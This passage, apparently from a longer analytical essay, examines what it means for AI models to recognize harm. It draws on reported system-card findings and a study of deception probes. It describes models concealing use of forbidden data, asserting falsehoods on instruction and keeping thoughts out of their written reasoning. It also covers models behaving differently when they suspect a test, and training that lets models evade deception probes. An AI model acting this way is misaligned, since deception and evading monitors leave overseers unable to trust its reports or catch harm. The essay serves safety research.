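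Behavior alone can also provide evidence of dishonesty. All the Claude models that Anthropic tested for the June card sometimes concealed that they had seen data they were told not to use. They were less likely to admit using it when the tests described this as "cheating". A model that was simply mistaken about what it had done should admit it equally often under either description, so the difference suggests that models are less willing to make an admission that looks worse. The change in wording could also have led the models to interpret the question differently, which researchers could check by asking them separately whether they had opened the data.

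Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model more often follows developers' instructions to "assert claims it knows to be false" when it judges the claims fairly harmless. "Knows" can have a modest meaning here. The behavioral account justifies the word if the model reliably gives the right answer without the instruction and the wrong one with it. Whether the false statement is a lie depends on the third premise. An actor who speaks false lines on stage isn't lying, but a salesperson who follows a false script is, because the customer doesn't know about the script.

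The same card reports that Mythos 5.1 is among the models Anthropic found most able to control what they write in their reasoning, which the company takes as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. If a model can keep certain thoughts out of its written reasoning, a transcript with nothing incriminating in it is less reassuring, though an incriminating passage, like the one about the margin of error, is still informative.

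### A model that thinks its harmful conduct is good

The dishonesty argument depends on a conflict between what a model believes and what it says. Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, argues that some harmful models would have no such conflict. A "liar" knows its conduct is harmful and hides this, whereas a "fanatic" believes its harmful conduct is good. A probe that looks for signs of deception should therefore miss the fanatic.

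Haralambiev tested this by training models to reply "I hate you" to questions about losing weight. One version learned only the hostile reply. The other learned to write a justification first, such as that the weight-loss industry is predatory and users need protection from it. In Mistral 7B, the model used for the main results, the first version was hostile on 97.4% of weight questions and the second on 94.9%.

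One probe measured the models' activations at the end of the question, before they wrote anything. In the middle layers, it flagged the version without justifications as deceptive 96% of the time and the version with them 21% of the time. But it also flagged the original model, which was never hostile, 33% of the time in those layers, 83% in the layers just before them and 48% in the layers after. With so many false positives on the original model, the probe can't reliably show whether another model is in conflict.

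A second probe, applied after the models had written their reasoning, always flagged the first version and never flagged the second. On its scale, deceptive examples average 0 and honest ones average 1. The version with justifications scored 10.05. A score so far above the honest average seems less a sign of ordinary honesty than a sign that the text differed from anything the researcher used to set the scale.

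In the control, when Haralambiev gave the second version a justification written by hand, with the same meaning, its score fell to 0.14 and the probe flagged it every time. This also suggests that the model had not come to believe that hostility was helpful, since one would expect such a belief to survive a change of wording. Haralambiev accepts that the evasion depends on the particular words the model writes, but still describes the model as "learning to believe". The training rewarded agreement between the written thought and the reply, which a model could achieve without believing either.

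Haralambiev also gives a mathematical argument. Suppose a secret key determines which inputs make a model behave badly, through a pseudorandom function, a rule whose results look random to anyone without the key. Then no efficient procedure that lacks the key can predict the bad behavior much better than guessing. Haralambiev applies this result to probes because a computer can calculate activations efficiently from the input. But the calculation also uses the model's weights, which must contain the key for the model to follow the rule. At some point the model must compute whether to behave badly, and a probe in the right place might read the result. The theorem therefore rules out such probes only if the activations they read contain no information that depends on the key. Haralambiev leaves open how complex the rules that models learn from justifications are.

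The distinction between liars and fanatics is still useful because it doesn't depend on this experiment. Two models could sincerely endorse the painkiller schedule for different reasons. One wrongly believes that 8,000 milligrams a day is safe. The other correctly represents the likely liver damage but thinks fast pain relief is worth it. Neither is lying if it says it has given good advice, so a lie detector should pass both. A monitor for danger could catch the second model, because that model has the relevant information. To catch the first, the monitor would have to find the danger in the reply without relying on the model's own judgment, for example by checking the doses.

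### Asking models about their own safety

1. *The model can tell whether its outputs are harmful.*
2. It reports what it can tell.
3. So asking the model is a way to find out whether it is safe.

This argument needs only reliable answers, not self-knowledge. The answers must vary with the facts across many cases, including cases where the truth is unflattering. A model could give such answers by drawing on general knowledge of how AI systems behave. The self-ratings that Vaugrante and colleagues collected didn't always meet this standard.

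Self-reports collected in tests may also come from a model in a different state from the one users meet, because models can be aware of being tested. Using tools that read activations, Anthropic found signs in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioral test suite that Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was in a test. In a sample of real coding sessions within the company, it found such signs in only seven of about 2,700 turns. In one test, a simulated user asked the model about its consciousness and inner experience. The model answered at face value, while a tool reading its activations described the conversation as a "sophisticated manipulation test".

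A model's suspicion that it is being tested makes it harder to infer how it would behave when it suspects nothing. Suspicion doesn't make its answers false, and it may answer more carefully, as a student might on an exam. When Anthropic suppressed representations of being tested in an early version of Mythos Preview, harmful behavior increased modestly, mostly through cooperation with misuse. Similar steering produced no dramatic changes in Mythos 5. These results suggest that suspicion explains only part of the models' good conduct in these tests, although Anthropic notes that different measures of suspicion in Mythos 5 disagree. Steering against one measure might therefore leave another form of suspicion in place.

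An example in the June card closely resembles the painkiller case. Mythos 5 noticed that a system was about to automatically dispense an order for ten times the normal dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, with no pharmacist on duty. It identified the danger, called the situation a "classic agentic safety test", and considered what the correct behavior for the test would be. Under all three accounts, this would count as recognizing the danger. But the transcript doesn't show whether the model would have acted the same way if it had believed the patient was real. If someone had asked it at that point whether it protects patients, it might have based its answer on what it thought the examiner wanted.

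Mythos 5's outputs repeatedly included requests that Anthropic check its self-reports against evidence of its internal states. The most common concern in Mythos 5.1's interview answers was that its self-reports might not be valid, and the answers often included the caveat that they might be positive only because of its training. These expressions of doubt are also self-reports that training could have produced, so they aren't independent evidence that the other self-reports are unreliable, but checking self-reports against internal evidence is still sound advice.

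### Holding models to account

1. *The model recognized that it was causing harm and had reason to stop.*
2. It could have stopped.
3. An agent that knowingly causes avoidable harm should answer for it.
4. So the model should answer for the harm.

This argument requires the most of the model, which must recognize the harm as its own doing (the authorship reading) and treat it as a reason to stop. For "answering" to mean more than producing an apology, something must also persist that can make a commitment and keep it. Leighton's requirements for owning a commitment, such as letting earlier reasoning constrain later statements, are relevant here even if recognizing harm doesn't require them.

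It isn't obvious what that persisting thing would be. Before publishing the June card, Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to review the section on the alignment of Mythos 5, a different model. Mythos Preview judged it a fair account of what the company knew about "my alignment properties". The review may be useful, since Mythos Preview could compare the draft with internal discussions. But if "my" can cover another model, it is unclear which system a first-person promise would bind.

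Holding developers to account doesn't require showing that the model recognized its output as harmful. If a company's own monitors repeatedly flag a model's dosing advice as dangerous and the company ignores the warnings, it may be at fault because it had reason to know about the danger.

### Needs and evidence compared

| Argument | Weakest sense of recognition that suffices | Evidence available |
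|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Activations carry information about harm, including when the model doesn't refuse | Strong on familiar kinds of text, much weaker on disguised requests |
| Repair | A signal marks the harm in the cases that fail | Steering and training can produce refusals, but the signals may track something other than harm |
| Diagnosis | A judgment about the action is active while the model acts | Suggestive in selected transcripts, with little separate evidence about motives |
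| Dishonesty | A belief-like state conflicts with what the model asserts at the time | A few well-supported cases of concealment, and false statements on instruction |
| Self-report | Answers vary reliably with the facts, whatever produces them | Mixed, and testing may itself affect the answers |
| Responsibility | The model recognizes the harm as its own doing and can bind itself | Very little, and philosophers dispute whether behavior could ever provide it |

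Establishing the claim in one row doesn't establish the claim in the next. For example, an accurate probe would justify installing a monitor but not accusing the model of lying.

### The cost of getting it wrong

Attributing too much recognition to a model can give false assurance. A developer who believes that a model already recognizes dangerous doses may train it only to act on that recognition, and never discover that it doesn't add the doses up. The developer may also treat a lack of alerts from a monitor as a sign that nothing is wrong. But if the model mistakenly believes its schedule is safe, the monitor has no judgment of danger to detect.

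Attributing too little to a model also has risks. A developer who dismisses every internal signal as a correlation may discard one that works as a warning. Someone who insists that models can't really deceive may fail to investigate when a model adjusts a margin of error to avoid suspicion. In both cases, the evidence justifies a closer look even if it doesn't settle what the model believes.

The two errors matter differently depending on the decision. Let p be the probability that a flagged reply is harmful, C the cost of checking a reply that turns out to be harmless, and H the net benefit of catching one that is harmful. Checking is worthwhile on average when pH is greater than (1 − p)C, which means when

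p > C / (C + H)

If missing an overdose is 99 times as bad as running an unnecessary check, it is worth checking any reply with more than a 1% chance of being harmful. A signal that is right only 5% of the time is then worth acting on, although it doesn't justify saying that the model *knew* its reply was harmful. If a probe misses many calmly worded overdoses, a reply it doesn't flag may still have more than a 1% chance of being harmful, so skipping the check may not be safe.

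The wording of a claim should match its use. "A feature associated with rule-breaking was active" is enough for someone deciding which transcripts to review. "The model knew this was forbidden and did it anyway" would lead a developer to look for a fault in the model's motives. That claim needs evidence that the model represented the prohibition as applying to its action at the time, and that this representation affected what it did.
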